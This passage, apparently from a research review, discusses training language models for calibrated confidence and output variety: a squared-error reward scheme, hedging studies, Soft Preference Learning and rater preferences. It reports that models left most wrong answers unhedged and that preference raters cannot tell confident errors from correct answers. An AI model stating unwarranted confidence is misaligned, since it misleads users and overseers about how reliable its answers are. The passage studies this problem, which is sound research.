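| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, with 100% confidence | 1.00 |
| Right, with 60% confidence | 0.84 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Wrong, with 60% confidence | −0.36 |
| Wrong, with 100% confidence | −1.00 |

Preference comparisons don't guarantee candor, because a rater who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether a confident response is right or wrong.

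Measuring whether models follow these rules is harder, because a tester has to estimate how confident a model really is. The closest evidence comes from two studies of hedging. Liu and Cohan found that GPT-5's choice of hedge revealed little about its confidence, and Sadi and colleagues found that five open models, including one from OpenAI, left most wrong answers unhedged. Neither study set out to test compliance with a developer's rules, but in both, the models fell well short of what the rules describe.

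### Can one method do both?

Soft Preference Learning comes closest to improving variety and calibration together. On the two multiple-choice tests where DPO had worsened a Mistral model's calibration, training with a higher α produced better calibration than the SFT model's, with accuracy similar to DPO's. The chat experiments showed greater variety, but they used a different starting model and different preference data. The math experiments used the same training setup as the calibration tests, so there is some evidence that the same kind of training can improve both variety and calibration.

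The calibration result concerns the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters A to D. A developer could also correct these by adjusting the temperature after training. Slocum and colleagues didn't measure whether the model expressed more doubt in words.

The squared-error reward can improve candor while reducing variety. Suppose a model thinks one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If it always gives the first and states 60% confidence, it earns 0.36 on average. If it gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, with accurate confidence for each, it earns only 0.28. The reward therefore trains the model to repeat one answer and state its confidence accurately, which suits factual questions but would be a poor way to train a model to write stories.

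A model could avoid this conflict by listing several answers with a confidence for each. *Forty Shades of Blue* mentions a related method, multi-answer reinforcement learning, which trains a model to put several different answers in one response. Scoring each confidence by its squared error would reward the model for honestly reporting how likely it thinks each answer is, as long as someone could check the answers.

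There is little evidence on whether people like the results. The papers on variety mostly measured quality with reward models or judge models, which may favor typical text, the same bias these methods are meant to offset. In the work on expressed doubt, people who judged LACIE's answers made better decisions, but that doesn't show that they liked the hedges. In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters chose the text with a hedge slightly less than half the time. A developer who chose between two models by counting raters' votes could therefore reject the one whose users make fewer mistakes.
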